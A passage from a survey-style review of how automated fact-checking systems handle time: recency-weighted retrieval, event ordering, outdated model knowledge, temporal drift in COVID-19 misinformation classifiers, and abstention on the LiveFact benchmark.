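Under this rule, a page loses half its score about every seven days. Suppose the system checks the flood claim on day 12. The report from day 2 has a similarity of 0.9 but is ten days old, so it scores 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.33. Yesterday's report, with the higher count, has a similarity of only 0.7 but scores 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63, so it now ranks first.

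The same rule fails on claims about history, such as the claim that Crimea belonged to Russia until 1954. A ten-year-old history article with a similarity of 0.9 scores practically zero. Yesterday's news report about Crimea scores 0.36 and ranks above the article, even though its similarity is only 0.4 and it says nothing about 1954.

Adding the two quantities avoids this. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses the rule

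score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days ÷ 14)

An old page can now lose at most 0.3 points. The table applies both rules to the four pages.

| Claim | Page | Similarity | Age | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood deaths | Old count | 0.9 | 10 days | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Flood deaths | New count | 0.7 | 1 day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Crimea until 1954 | History article | 0.9 | 10 years | 0.00 | 0.63 |
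| Crimea until 1954 | News report | 0.4 | 1 day | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Adding the scores ranks the Crimea pair correctly but puts the old flood count above the new one. If freshness halved every three days instead of every 14, the rule would rank both pairs correctly, scoring the new flood count 0.73 and the old one 0.66. But nobody knows in advance how quickly freshness should fall for a new event.

Grofsky's experiments on computer security data also showed that the rule's success depends heavily on its settings. On 849,579 computer login records, the rule always found the newest relevant record when he tuned the recency weight to that dataset, but never found it with the setting he had chosen on artificial data. On descriptions of software flaws, it succeeded in 60% of cases, while similarity alone never did. He also found that the rule has to score a broad pool of documents, because the newest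 relevant one is often not among the closest matches. This makes the rule harder to use in fact-checking systems that first narrow the pool with BM25.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* proposes different rates for different kinds of facts. The paper (2026) multiplies similarity by

freshness = exp(−(age ÷ τ)^κ)

where τ is the shelf life of that kind of fact and κ controls how abruptly it expires. In a medical example, two records of a patient's treatment match the question "What is Patient A's current status?" equally well, and only their age shows which treatment is current. During the flood, a death count might have a shelf life of a few hours, while the name of the river would never expire. The system would have to recognise what kind of fact each passage contains, and a mistake there would bring back the same errors.

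### Training a model to rank evidence by date

Allein and colleagues tried to teach a fact-checking model which dates matter. They used MultiFC, a dataset of 34,924 claims from 26 fact-checking sites, with up to ten search results per claim. During training, they penalised the model whenever its ranking of the evidence differed from the one given by a rule about dates.

They tested four such rules and illustrated them with a claim from 16 March 2018 that a federal judge had nullified election results in Pennsylvania. Its evidence included pages from 13 March, 16 March and June 2018, and from February 1994. The table shows how each rule orders these pages and how much it changed accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the study's three models, an LSTM and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT).

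| Rule | Order, best first | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | June, 16 March, 13 March, 1994 | +2.7 | −1.3 |
| Newest first, ignoring pages after the claim | 16 March, 13 March, 1994 | +1.5 | −7.7 |
| Closest to the date of the claim | 16 March, 13 March, June, 1994 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Closest to the dates of the other evidence | 13 March, 16 March, June, 1994 | −7.7 | +2.0 |

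No single rule noticeably helped both models. The study's main gains are larger, at 7.4 points for the LSTM and 3.6 for DistilBERT, because they use the best rule for each of the 26 sites. The researchers say they chose the rules on separate development data, but in their detailed LSTM results, the chosen rule's accuracy equals the best of the four on the test data at every site. Fact-checkers can't test which rule works best on a new claim before choosing one, so 7.4 points is probably too optimistic.

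More encouragingly, sites that mostly check politics, the economy and other time-sensitive subjects benefited more than sites that also cover food, language or animals.

Even the small gains are hard to interpret because leaked evidence is common in MultiFC and generally newer than the claim. Ranking the newest pages first moves leaked evidence up, so the model may have improved by finding the published fact-check. The LSTM gained less when the rule ignored later pages, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

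### Shared timelines

In the 2023 study by Allein and colleagues, the model learns which dates are best instead of following a fixed rule. Software finds each document's publication date and the times mentioned in its text, such as "27 June 2022", "Christmas 2022" or "mid-September". It converts these to days before or after the claim, which places the claim and all the evidence on one timeline. It then sorts the numbers into about 20 intervals, which are narrow around the date of the claim and wider further away. The model learns a vector for each interval and combines it with the vector for the text, so it can learn to give a page from the same day more weight than one from three years earlier.

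Adding the timeline raised the LSTM's accuracy on MultiFC from 55.2% to 64.2%, and its macro F1 from 0.32 to 0.47. A small transformer based on RoBERTa gained almost nothing. Its accuracy stayed at 69.5%, and its macro F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.57, which is within the variation between training runs. The transformer was more accurate without the timeline than the LSTM was with it.

Current systems use transformers, so this result is weak evidence for adding a timeline to them. The researchers suggest that the transformer's size and extensive earlier training explain the difference. The software may also have limited the gain by missing dates. In a small manual check, it found only 56% of the time expressions in the text.

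### True events in the wrong order

A claim can be false even though every event in it happened, because it gets their timing wrong. *ChronoFact* (Barik, Hsu and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a claim that implies Russia and Ukraine held a series of ceasefire talks in March 2023, after a bombardment. The talks took place in February 2022. A system that checks each event separately will find evidence for all of them and accept the claim.

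Their system, also called ChronoFact, compares the order of events as well:

1. Software splits the claim and the evidence into events, with their dates where the text gives them.
2. It compares each event in the claim with each event in the evidence, averaging three similarity scores for individual words, overall meaning and date.
3. A classifier uses the closest matches to label each event in the claim as supported, refuted or not enough evidence.
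4. An LLM puts the most relevant events in chronological order, and another classifier estimates whether the claim has the order right.
5. A final classifier combines all this into a verdict.

Training pushes the verdict towards the logical rule that a claim is supported only if all its events are supported and their order is correct. The rule sets the claim's support to the lowest of the individual values. If three events have support of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 but their order has only 0.10, the claim gets 0.10.

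Barik and her co-authors tested ChronoFact on 3,735 claims that GPT had written from dated facts in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. They created the false claims by reordering the events. ChronoFact reached a macro F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o. Without its classifier for the order of events, ChronoFact scored 0.77. On real claims involving times or dates, ChronoFact scored 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.53, but removing that classifier lowered ChronoFact's score by only about 0.01. The order of events evidently matters much less in ordinary claims than in ones built to test it. ChronoFact probably owes part of its lead to training on these datasets, which GPT-4o did not receive.

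In a sample of 50 errors on the artificial claims, 82% involved claims that indicated time with words like "thereafter" and "later" instead of dates. People often write this way about events they have just seen, so this weakness could be serious when checking breaking news.

*Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) extends the idea from single claims to whole articles. Its example comes from the first impeachment of Donald Trump. According to one version of events, Congressman Adam Schiff gave his account of Trump's call with the Ukrainian president before the White House released its memorandum of the call. Both events happened, but the memorandum came out a day before Schiff spoke.

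Retrieval makes such errors harder to catch when similar events recur. If a politician gave several speeches on the same subject, the search may return one that fits the article's false timeline. Wang and colleagues therefore built DelSA, a system that chooses the evidence for each event in light of the others. An LLM identifies the order of events claimed in the article, and the system compares it with the order of the dates in the evidence. During training, the LLM also writes rules for choosing evidence, based on cases where a different choice corrected a verdict or made it wrong.

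DelSA was tested on ChronoFake, a new set of 30,706 articles made from real events on Wikipedia. Some of the true articles contain flashbacks, so a program cannot succeed just by checking whether an article tells its events in order. DelSA did better than the existing methods it was compared with. However, it depends on dated evidence about past events, and exact times are often unknown in the first hours of a crisis.

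### Outdated facts in the model's memory

An LLM that has retrieved the latest death count may still rely on what it learned in training for the background. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 named Tom Wolf, although Josh Shapiro had succeeded him in 2023. A fact-checking system with the same outdated information could reject a true claim that Governor Shapiro had ordered an evacuation.

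The example comes from *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), which looks for a way to detect facts that have changed since a model's training cut-off. A model's confidence is little help, because it can be as high for an outdated answer as for a correct one. The researchers instead examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. They used Wikidata to write 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company, and noted which answers had changed after each model's cut-off. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that multiplies the numbers in one layer by learned weights and adds them up to predict whether the fact has changed.

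The probe scored an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.93 on six models when tested on facts it had not seen in training. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the NBC News test, so guessing gives 0.5. Methods based on the model's confidence, its consistency or signs of incorrect answers averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. In a simulation where a system could look up only 20% of the questions, the probe identified 63% of the outdated answers, while a measure of the model's uncertainty identified 45%.

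A probe can use a model's hidden states to detect a change that happened after the model's training. The model cannot have learned about the event itself, so the probe must be detecting something that tends to go with change, possibly how often the post gets a new holder. A formula based only on that frequency scored 0.71 on the facts that had changed before the cut-off, while the probe scored 0.91 on the same facts, so frequency is at most part of the explanation. The probe also worked better for facts that appeared more often with dates in a large collection of training text.

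The method has limits for news. A model's memory contains nothing about a new flood, so there is no outdated fact to detect. The probe also needs the model's internal numbers, which companies do not usually give to users of their commercial models. The six models tested were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the result holds for much larger ones.

Even when a system looks up the current answer, the model has to use it instead of what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments with seemingly contradictory results. In a 2021 experiment, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and the models still gave the answer they had learned in training 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment, models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was a fluent text written to contradict their learned answer.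 Another study gave models 50 to 100 passages and found that they reverted to their learned answer in fewer than 3.6% of cases. The paper attributes these differences mainly to the quality and amount of the evidence.

This helps retrieval as long as the retrieved text is current, but a plausible text can also override a correct memory. On questions that GPT-5.2 could answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it received highly plausible text that contradicted the answer. An old report from a respected newspaper could mislead a model in the same way.

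There is no simple way to make a model rely on the evidence it is given. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research on attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention mechanism. Some heads promote answers from memory and others promote answers from the supplied text, but they can swap roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly, so adjusting one head may not work reliably. The training data can also contain several versions of a fact that has changed over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) concludes that researchers still need better ways to measure such conflicts within a model's memory. A more practical remedy may be to train models to abstain when their evidence is removed, which worked well on FEVER. This makes a model less likely to answer from memory, but it does not help it choose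 between an old page and a new one.

### When reliable sources are wrong at first

On day 2 of the flood, the official count of 40 was recent but too low. Filtering by date or trusted source would not have caught the error, because the best evidence available was wrong.

Scientific findings also go out of date, though more slowly. Deng, Wang and Stevenson (2025), in *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking*, argue that systems need to track citations to avoid relying on outdated findings. A program could follow citations from a study to later papers that confirm or contradict it. This is hard to test with existing datasets. SciFact-Open, the largest for scientific claims, contains 500,000 abstracts without the full papers or their citations, while PubMed covers more than 37 million publications.

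Citation tracking would help most with questions that scientists have had time to study. In the first weeks of an outbreak, a new paper has few or no citations, and a study that will later contradict it may not have started. A citation alone also does not show whether the citing paper agrees, so the system would still have to read that paper.

For news, a system can keep a record of each fact and retire the old value when a new one arrives. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) compares this kind of memory with methods based on recency alone, and notes that sorting by recency can sacrifice relevance. Replacing old values works well when a ministry raises its death count from 40 to 63, but badly when the next figure is 200, from a much less reliable anonymous post. The system therefore needs to consider who issued a figure as well as when. It also has to recognise copies, since ten articles repeating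 the ministry's count add no evidence to the ministry's own statement.

A more modest approach is to check who reported what. "The ministry reported 40 deaths on day 2" remains true whatever the final count is. But most readers want to know how many people died, and a "supported" label may make a provisional number look final. On day 2, the best available verdict is probably "supported", with the date, the source and a warning that people are still missing.

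## What did the COVID-19 pandemic show about these systems?

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-documented test of automated fact-checking on a changing event. Professional fact-checkers published over 900% more fact-checks about it in March 2020 than in January, according to *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking*. Researchers soon built datasets of pandemic claims and trained dozens of models on them. Most of these were encoder models from 2018 to 2021 or older designs, so their scores are out of date. The reasons they failed are still useful because newer models have fixed only some of those problems.

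### Trained in May, tested in November

Many pandemic-era systems judged claims by their wording alone, so they worked only as long as new falsehoods resembled old ones. Chen and Hasan (2021), in *Navigating the Kaleidoscope of COVID-19 Misinformation Using Deep Learning*, tested how long such systems keep working. They used CoAID, a dataset of true and false tweets and news articles about COVID-19, with batches from May, July, September and November 2020. They trained models on the May batch and tested them on the other three.

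The topics of the tweets changed quickly. In May the most frequent words were "covid" and "coronavirus", along with general terms such as "health" and "spread". "Mask" joined the top ten in July, and "school", "child" and "travel" became prominent in September. By November the list included "trump", "fauci" and "vaccine". This is an example of temporal drift, a change over time in topics, wording or facts that makes a trained model less accurate.

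The table shows BERT's results on the tweets. The fourth column, calculated from the second, gives the accuracy of a program that labels every tweet as true.

| Test month | True tweets per false tweet | BERT's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "true" | BERT's F1 on false tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 46 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 0.12 |
| September | 17 | 94.2% | 94.4% | 0.00 |
| November | 96 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.67 |

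BERT's accuracy, though high, was no better than that of a program that never flags anything. BERT found 8% of the false tweets in July and none in September.

The apparent recovery in November probably depends on a single tweet. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 97 tweets, only one of them false. In that case, BERT would have flagged two tweets, one of them correctly. A simple network using GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 1.00 on every measure in November, after an F1 of 0.03 in July and 0.00 in September. With only one false tweet in the set, the network would have achieved that score by flagging that tweet and no others. Chen and Hasan acknowledge that their small test sets made the estimates noisy.

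Another striking result is probably a printing error. The paper reports "outstanding performance" on false tweets in September for a model called Text-GCN, with an F1 of 0.97, but also shows it getting every true tweet wrong. That is impossible, because about 94% of the tweets were true and the model's accuracy was 94.6%. The columns for true and false tweets are most likely swapped, which would mean the model labelled every tweet true and detected no misinformation.

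The news articles are a better test because more of them were false (about 19% in the July batch). The table shows each model's F1 on false articles, again after training only on May data. The first four models are transformers.

| Model | July | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| ALBERT | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| XLNet | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
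| ELMo, an older network that reads in sequence | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Word2Vec, fixed word vectors learned from CoAID | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

No model did well in all three months. The scores also did not fall steadily with time, so the age of the training data does not by itself predict how badly a model will do. Chen and Hasan favour the Word2Vec model because it learned its word meanings from pandemic text and did best overall, but in September it wrongly flagged 36% of the true articles. Anyone choosing a model from the July results would have picked this one or RoBERTa, and both failed in September.

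When Chen and Hasan retrained BERT on the May, July and September articles together, its F1 on the November articles rose from 0.01 to 0.79. The new training set was larger as well as more recent, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from recency. The Word2Vec model's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.67. The paper also reports that Word2Vec's F1 on tweets rose from 0.00 to 0.67, but it gives identical precision, recall and F1 for tweets and articles, so one set of figures may be a copying mistake.

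### Why most tests missed the drift

Researchers usually test a classifier by shuffling a dataset, training on most of it and testing on the rest. The training and test examples then come from the same months and often concern the same rumours. Wahle, Ashok and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, did this with 15 transformers and five pandemic datasets. BERT reached a macro F1 of 0.93 on one of these datasets, the CoAID news articles. In Chen and Hasan's test, BERT's macro F1 on CoAID articles works out at 0.45 in July, 0.41 in September and 0.33 in November.

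Part of that gap may come from the amount of training data, since Chen and Hasan used only one of the four batches. Mu, Song and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) by splitting the same datasets both at random and by date. Their data are not specific to COVID-19. On posts from 2016 to 2020 on the Chinese network Weibo, BERT was 92% accurate with a random split but 74% accurate when trained on the oldest posts and tested on the newest. On a set of English tweets, the accuracy of a model that used the replies to each post fell from 84% with a random split to 42% with a split by date. They found that the models did well mainly on posts that closely resembled ones in the training data.

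Wahle and colleagues tested whether models do better after training on text about the pandemic, which seemed likely because BERT's original training text predates COVID-19. They gave three models extra training on CORD-19, a large collection of scientific papers about coronaviruses. RoBERTa's macro F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.91 on a dataset of reliable and unreliable news, and from 0.64 to 0.78 on tweets about a drug treatment. On the other three datasets it fell, in one case from 0.53 to 0.40. Adding pandemic terms to the list of tokens RoBERTa recognises also made it worse, lowering its score on the drug tweets from 0.78 to 0.72.

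In a comparison of 15 models, extra training on pandemic text gave no general advantage. This may be partly because scientific papers are written very differently from tweets. A version of BERT trained on pandemic tweets had the best score of the 15 on one Twitter dataset (0.58) but the worst on a dataset of false news stories (0.40). Knowing the new words is evidently not enough, because a classifier also has to learn which new statements are false.

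### Other datasets and later months

In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) trained a classifier on each of nine datasets and tested each classifier on all nine. The one trained on CoAID had an F1 of 0.97 on CoAID's test set and between 0.47 and 0.79 on the other eight. Drift over time accounts for only part of this drop, because the datasets also define their labels differently. One, for example, records people's attitudes to the drug hydroxychloroquine.

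Suprem and Pu then let the classifier withhold its answer on unfamiliar posts. During training, software sorts the examples of each label into clusters of similar texts. The classifier withholds its answer to a new post if its prediction differs from the label of the nearest cluster, or if the post is too far from that cluster. With this rule, the CoAID classifier's F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.94 on a set of articles and from 0.55 to 0.68 on a set of social media posts, though it fell slightly on one dataset. Suprem and Pu do not report how many posts the classifier left unanswered. Someone would still have to check those posts, which could include most of the important ones during a new event.

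The longest record is COVID-TAD, a dataset of more than a billion tweets over 25 months, which Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022) present in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*. They trained classifiers on the first three months, starting in January 2020, and tested them on each later month. The accuracy of the BERT models fell towards that of random guessing. Models that also used information such as the number of likes and shares declined more slowly but ended with similar accuracy. Adding 11 older fake-news datasets to the training data made the results slightly worse.

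Retraining the classifier every two months slowed the decline, but after a few monthly updates it was close to guessing. The monthly updates caused catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. The best interval would probably differ for another event or training method.

These results are less certain than one might expect from such a large dataset. Suprem and colleagues plot the decline and the gains but give no exact figures. More importantly, software produced most of the labels. The labelling models were trained on the older fake-news datasets, and classifiers trained on one of these datasets averaged only 46% to 73% accuracy on the others. The labelling models probably suffered from drift too, so wrong labels in the later months may explain some of the measured decline. People labelled about 400 tweets per month, and the researchers kept only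 those on which all five annotators agreed.

A classifier that learns from fact-checks will always lag behind the fact-checkers, however often it is retrained. Retraining requires labelled examples of the new falsehoods, and those exist only after someone has checked them.

### Three datasets with evidence

A system that compares claims with evidence can check a rumour it has not seen before, but only if it can interpret the evidence. During the pandemic, much of that evidence came from scientific papers. Researchers had trained most of their models on FEVER's Wikipedia claims, and it was unclear how well these models would work on scientific text.

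In April 2020, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) released SciFact in *Fact or Fiction*. The dataset covers biomedicine in general and contains 1,409 claims and 5,183 research-paper abstracts. Annotators took sentences that cited another paper and rewrote them as short claims. Because cited papers normally support the sentences that cite them, an expert reversed some claims to create false ones. Other annotators read the cited abstracts, labelled each as supporting the claim, refuting it or giving no information, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

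Training on FEVER carried over only partly to SciFact. A system trained on FEVER scored an F1 of 0.36 when it had to find the right abstracts, label them and pick out the right sentences. A system whose training included SciFact's own data scored 0.47. When given the right abstracts, the two systems scored 0.52 and 0.73 respectively.

When labelling was tested as a separate step, training on FEVER first and SciFact second gave the best results, with 82% accuracy against 76% for SciFact alone. Training on FEVER seems to have helped the model recognise general expressions such as "is associated with". It was little use for selecting the important sentences, because they were full of scientific vocabulary.

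*COVID-Fact* (Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2021) introduced a dataset of claims about the pandemic. The dataset started with 22,646 posts from a strictly moderated Reddit forum, where every post had to link to a scientific or official source. After filtering, 1,296 post titles remained as true claims. Software created the 2,790 false claims by replacing an important word in a true claim and keeping the result if an entailment model rated it as a contradiction. For example, "Oxford vaccine triggers immune response" became "Oxford vaccine inhibits immune response".

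The table shows how well RoBERTa separated true from false claims after different kinds of training, when it received the correct evidence.

| Training data | F1 on COVID-Fact |
|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.47 |
| SciFact | 0.57 |
| MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs for entailment | 0.64 |
| COVID-Fact | 0.82 |
| FEVER and COVID-Fact together | 0.70 |

The FEVER model judged 48% of the claims correctly, less than the 68% it would have achieved by rejecting every claim. Pandemic data improved performance substantially, but the score of 0.82 was for claims with the evidence supplied. When the system also had to find the evidence, it got both the verdict and at least one evidence sentence right for only 43% of claims.

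The 0.82 may also overstate how well the model would handle real rumours. None of the claims labelled false had circulated, and each differs from a true claim by only a word or phrase. Some are not false. For example, the software changed "rare allergic reactions" to the Pfizer vaccine into "systemic allergic reactions", and both claims could be true. In the researchers' test, about a quarter of the altered claims that passed the filter did not contradict the original. COVID-Fact also has no label for "not enough evidence", so a model trained on it never learns to abstain.

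Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) introduced HealthVer, a dataset of real rather than artificial claims, in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*. According to *Health Misinformation in Social Networks* (2024), they entered questions about COVID-19 into a search engine and took claims from the results. They then used a transformer to find relevant papers in CORD-19, and people labelled how each piece of evidence related to the claim. The dataset has 14,330 pairs of claims and evidence. The 2021 paper reports that models trained on real medical claims did much better than models trained on artificial or general ones.

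Results on all three datasets suggest that encoder models learned some general reasoning from Wikipedia claims but needed examples from medicine to use it well. Experts or crowd workers took months to produce such examples. SciFact was available early because it was not specifically about the new virus.

### One claim, four dates

Wadden and colleagues also tested their system on 36 claims about COVID-19 written by a medical student, searching CORD-19 for evidence. The student judged the results plausible for 23 claims, meaning that at least half of the abstracts returned for each had a reasonable label and reasonable supporting sentences. This is a lenient standard, since up to half of the abstracts could be wrong. A later system, described in *Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI* (2020), produced plausible results for 30 of the 36 without any training on COVID-19 claims.

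One of the claims was that lopinavir/ritonavir, a combination of two HIV drugs, had produced favourable responses in coronavirus patients. The system returned one abstract in favour and one against. The first, from a Korean case report about a single patient, reported that virus levels fell after treatment. The second mentioned that the drugs had reportedly failed, to argue that chemists should develop new ones. Both labels are reasonable, but neither abstract settles whether the treatment works.

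A more precise version of the claim is that lopinavir/ritonavir reduces deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. The evidence on that version changed within five months.

| Date in 2020 | New evidence | Correct verdict at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | The *Journal of Korean Medical Science* publishes the case report on one patient. | Not enough evidence |
| 18 March | The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes a trial of 199 severely ill patients in Wuhan. Within 28 days, 19.2% of those assigned the drugs die, compared with 25.0% of the others. | Not enough evidence |
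| 29 June | The British RECOVERY trial announces that 22.1% of 1,596 patients assigned the drugs died within 28 days, compared with 21.3% of 3,376 on usual care. | Refuted |
| 4 July | The World Health Organization stops giving the drugs in its own trial, after interim results show little or no reduction in deaths. | Refuted |

The March trial is the hardest case for software. Fewer patients died in the group assigned the drugs, but with only 199 patients the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial's conclusion reported no observed benefit beyond standard care. A system might have returned "supported" based on the death rates alone, or "refuted" based on the conclusion alone. "Refuted" turned out to be right, but the evidence did not yet justify it.

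SciFact did not train systems to handle conflicting evidence, because no claim in the dataset has abstracts both for and against it. Wadden and colleagues labelled each abstract separately because, they argue, an overall verdict on a scientific claim requires a systematic review by experts. However, both of the COVID-19 examples they print have abstracts on each side, including the claim that the virus cannot thrive in warmer climates.

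### What retrieval fixed and what it did not

Current systems avoid several of these problems by searching for evidence and giving it to an LLM. An LLM with search can look up Omicron even if its training ended before the variant appeared. It doesn't need labelled examples to learn the wording of each new rumour, and it can update its answer without retraining, which avoids the risk of catastrophic forgetting from monthly updates.

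The need for medical training data has probably declined too, though it had not disappeared by 2023. *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023) tested systems on 1,504 claims from or based on the news, with journal articles as evidence. A specialised fact-checking system had an F1 of 0.77, and GPT-3.5 had 0.70. The researchers stress how much training on similar claims helped. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's models.

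Finding the right paper remains difficult in scientific fact-checking. Deng and colleagues measured how much of the reference evidence appeared in the first five search results. On Check-COVID, which has only 347 abstracts, BM25 found 68% of it. The best method, which also used a fact-checking model to check whether each abstract supported or refuted the claim, found 84%. On the much larger SciFact-Open, the figures were 38% and 63%. Systems built for the original SciFact lose at least 15 points of F1 on SciFact-Open.

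The retrieved papers can also disagree. *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (2025) notes that retrieval makes LLMs hallucinate less, but that their accuracy still varies with the wording of the question and the consistency of the documents. Its system, CIBER, looks for evidence for and against a claim. This sensibly guards against stopping at the first study that agrees, but in March 2020 it would have found a case report and a small trial, neither of which could settle the question.

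Tests of recent LLMs on COVID-19 claims are also contaminated, because the models were trained on years of later research, including the final results on lopinavir/ritonavir. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would do in the second month of a new outbreak.

Preferring newer research only partly solves the problem. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment on health questions in which a system scored an F1 of 0.59 with papers from 2020 onwards and 0.50 with papers going back to 1980. That kind of filter would have made no difference to the lopinavir/ritonavir claim, because every source in the table dates from 2020. To get the right verdict in July, a system had to give a trial with almost 5,000 patients more weight than a report on one patient.

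## Can models tell when the evidence is not yet in?

LiveFact, a benchmark of current news, gives a model the same claim with the evidence cut off at three different dates to test whether it abstains when the evidence is not yet in. A benchmark that stores only the final verdict on lopinavir/ritonavir cannot show whether a system would have abstained in March 2020, before the evidence was in.

### How LiveFact works

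The first edition of *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers November 2025. Every day that month, the researchers' software collected stories from the "World" section of Google News. Removing duplicates and minor items left 737 events. The researchers then searched Google for coverage of each event and sorted it by date. The first set of evidence ends three days before the headline's date, the second on that date and the third three days after it. They chose three days because coverage usually peaked within 48 to 72 hours of the headline.

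OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about these events, usually six per event, with two real, two fake and two "ambiguous", meaning hard to verify. The researchers reviewed every claim at least three times. The published data, *livefact 2025 11*, include a story about the theft of the French crown jewels from the Louvre. One real claim is that five more suspects were arrested. A fake one is that a former curator sold the thieves the museum's security codes for €250,000. An ambiguous one is that prosecutors made the arrests to deflect criticism of the museum's security.

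A model receives a claim, one of the three sets of evidence and a short note on the people and organisations involved, and answers "real", "fake" or "ambiguous". The researchers mark the answer against the final truth, whatever evidence the model had, and also against the label that a human reader could justify from that evidence. For example, if the evidence predates the Louvre arrests, a true claim about them should get "real" under the first marking and "ambiguous" under the second. The table shows how the labels change under the second marking.

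| Evidence ends | Real | Fake | Ambiguous | Share ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before the headline | 346 | 348 | 3,698 | 84.2% |
| On the headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 | 36.4% |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 | 33.9% |

The "ambiguous" label covers two kinds of claim. Of the 3,698 ambiguous claims in the earliest set, about 2,225 were real or fake claims whose evidence had not yet appeared. o4-mini wrote the other 1,473 to be unverifiable, and these account for nearly all the ambiguous claims in the last set. So only the earliest set really tests whether a model can tell that evidence has not yet appeared.

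### Which models abstained

Xu and colleagues tested 18 models. In the table, all columns except the last use the marking based on available evidence. The last column is LiveFact's overall average, which combines both markings.

| Model | Accuracy, 3 days before | Macro F1, 3 days before | Accuracy, 3 days after | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 0.64 | 77.3% | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 0.61 | 71.9% | 66.0 |
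| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 78.7% | 0.60 | 50.1% | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.9% | 0.56 | 71.2% | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64.6% | 0.55 | 76.8% | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.0% | 0.55 | 63.8% | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 0.55 | 74.1% | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 0.54 | 82.0% | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.3% | 0.54 | 69.7% | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 0.54 | 80.8% | 72.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.2% | 0.51 | 81.6% | 72.1 |
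| Kimi K2 Thinking | 58.1% | 0.42 | 54.1% | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 0.38 | 64.7% | 55.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.5% | 0.37 | 67.3% | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 23.7% | 0.34 | 69.4% | 55.9 |
| Three Llama base models | 8% | 0.05 | 33% | about 22 |
| Always answering "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 0.30 | 33.9% | 30.9 |

Llama 3.3 70B was the most overconfident of the models trained to follow instructions. It used evidence fairly well when it had some, but it abstained on fewer than 30% of the early claims that called for it. Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b also gave too many definite answers. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did well on the earliest set but got only half the claims right with the fullest evidence, which suggests that it often abstains whether or not it has a reason to.

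Some of the low scores have little to do with judgement. The three base models were not trained to follow instructions, and one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, got exactly the scores a program would get by always answering "real". Kimi K2 and the two gpt-oss models write out long reasoning first, and the original limit of 128 tokens cut them off before they reached an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased Kimi K2's average score from 1.8 to 54.6 and gpt-oss-120b's from 26.1 to 72.1.

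### A program that always answers "ambiguous"

Xu and colleagues conclude that capable models recognise claims that early evidence cannot settle. Accuracy on the earliest set is weak evidence for this, because a program that always answered "ambiguous" would be right 84.2% of the time, more often than any of the 18 models.

LiveFact notes this imbalance and also reports macro F1, which is better evidence. The program that always answers "ambiguous" would score 0.91 on that label and zero on the other two, for a macro F1 of 0.30. GPT-5.2 scored 0.64. Since its F1 on "ambiguous" cannot be above 1, its average F1 on "real" and "fake" must be at least 0.46. It therefore correctly judged a fair number of the 694 claims that the early evidence could settle. This looks much better than the AVeriTeC winners' scores of 0.12 or less on "not enough evidence", but LiveFact supplies the evidence and does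 not test retrieval.

Their "reasoning gap" is less useful. It is a model's early accuracy marked against the evidence minus its early accuracy marked against the final truth. They call models with a large gap "uncertainty aware", and Llama 3.1 8B (38.0 points) and Qwen3-32B (37.6) have the largest. But the program that always answers "ambiguous" would have a gap of 50.7 points, so a large positive gap may only mean that the model abstains indiscriminately. A negative gap, like the −21.2 of Llama 3.3 70B, is still a good sign of overconfidence.

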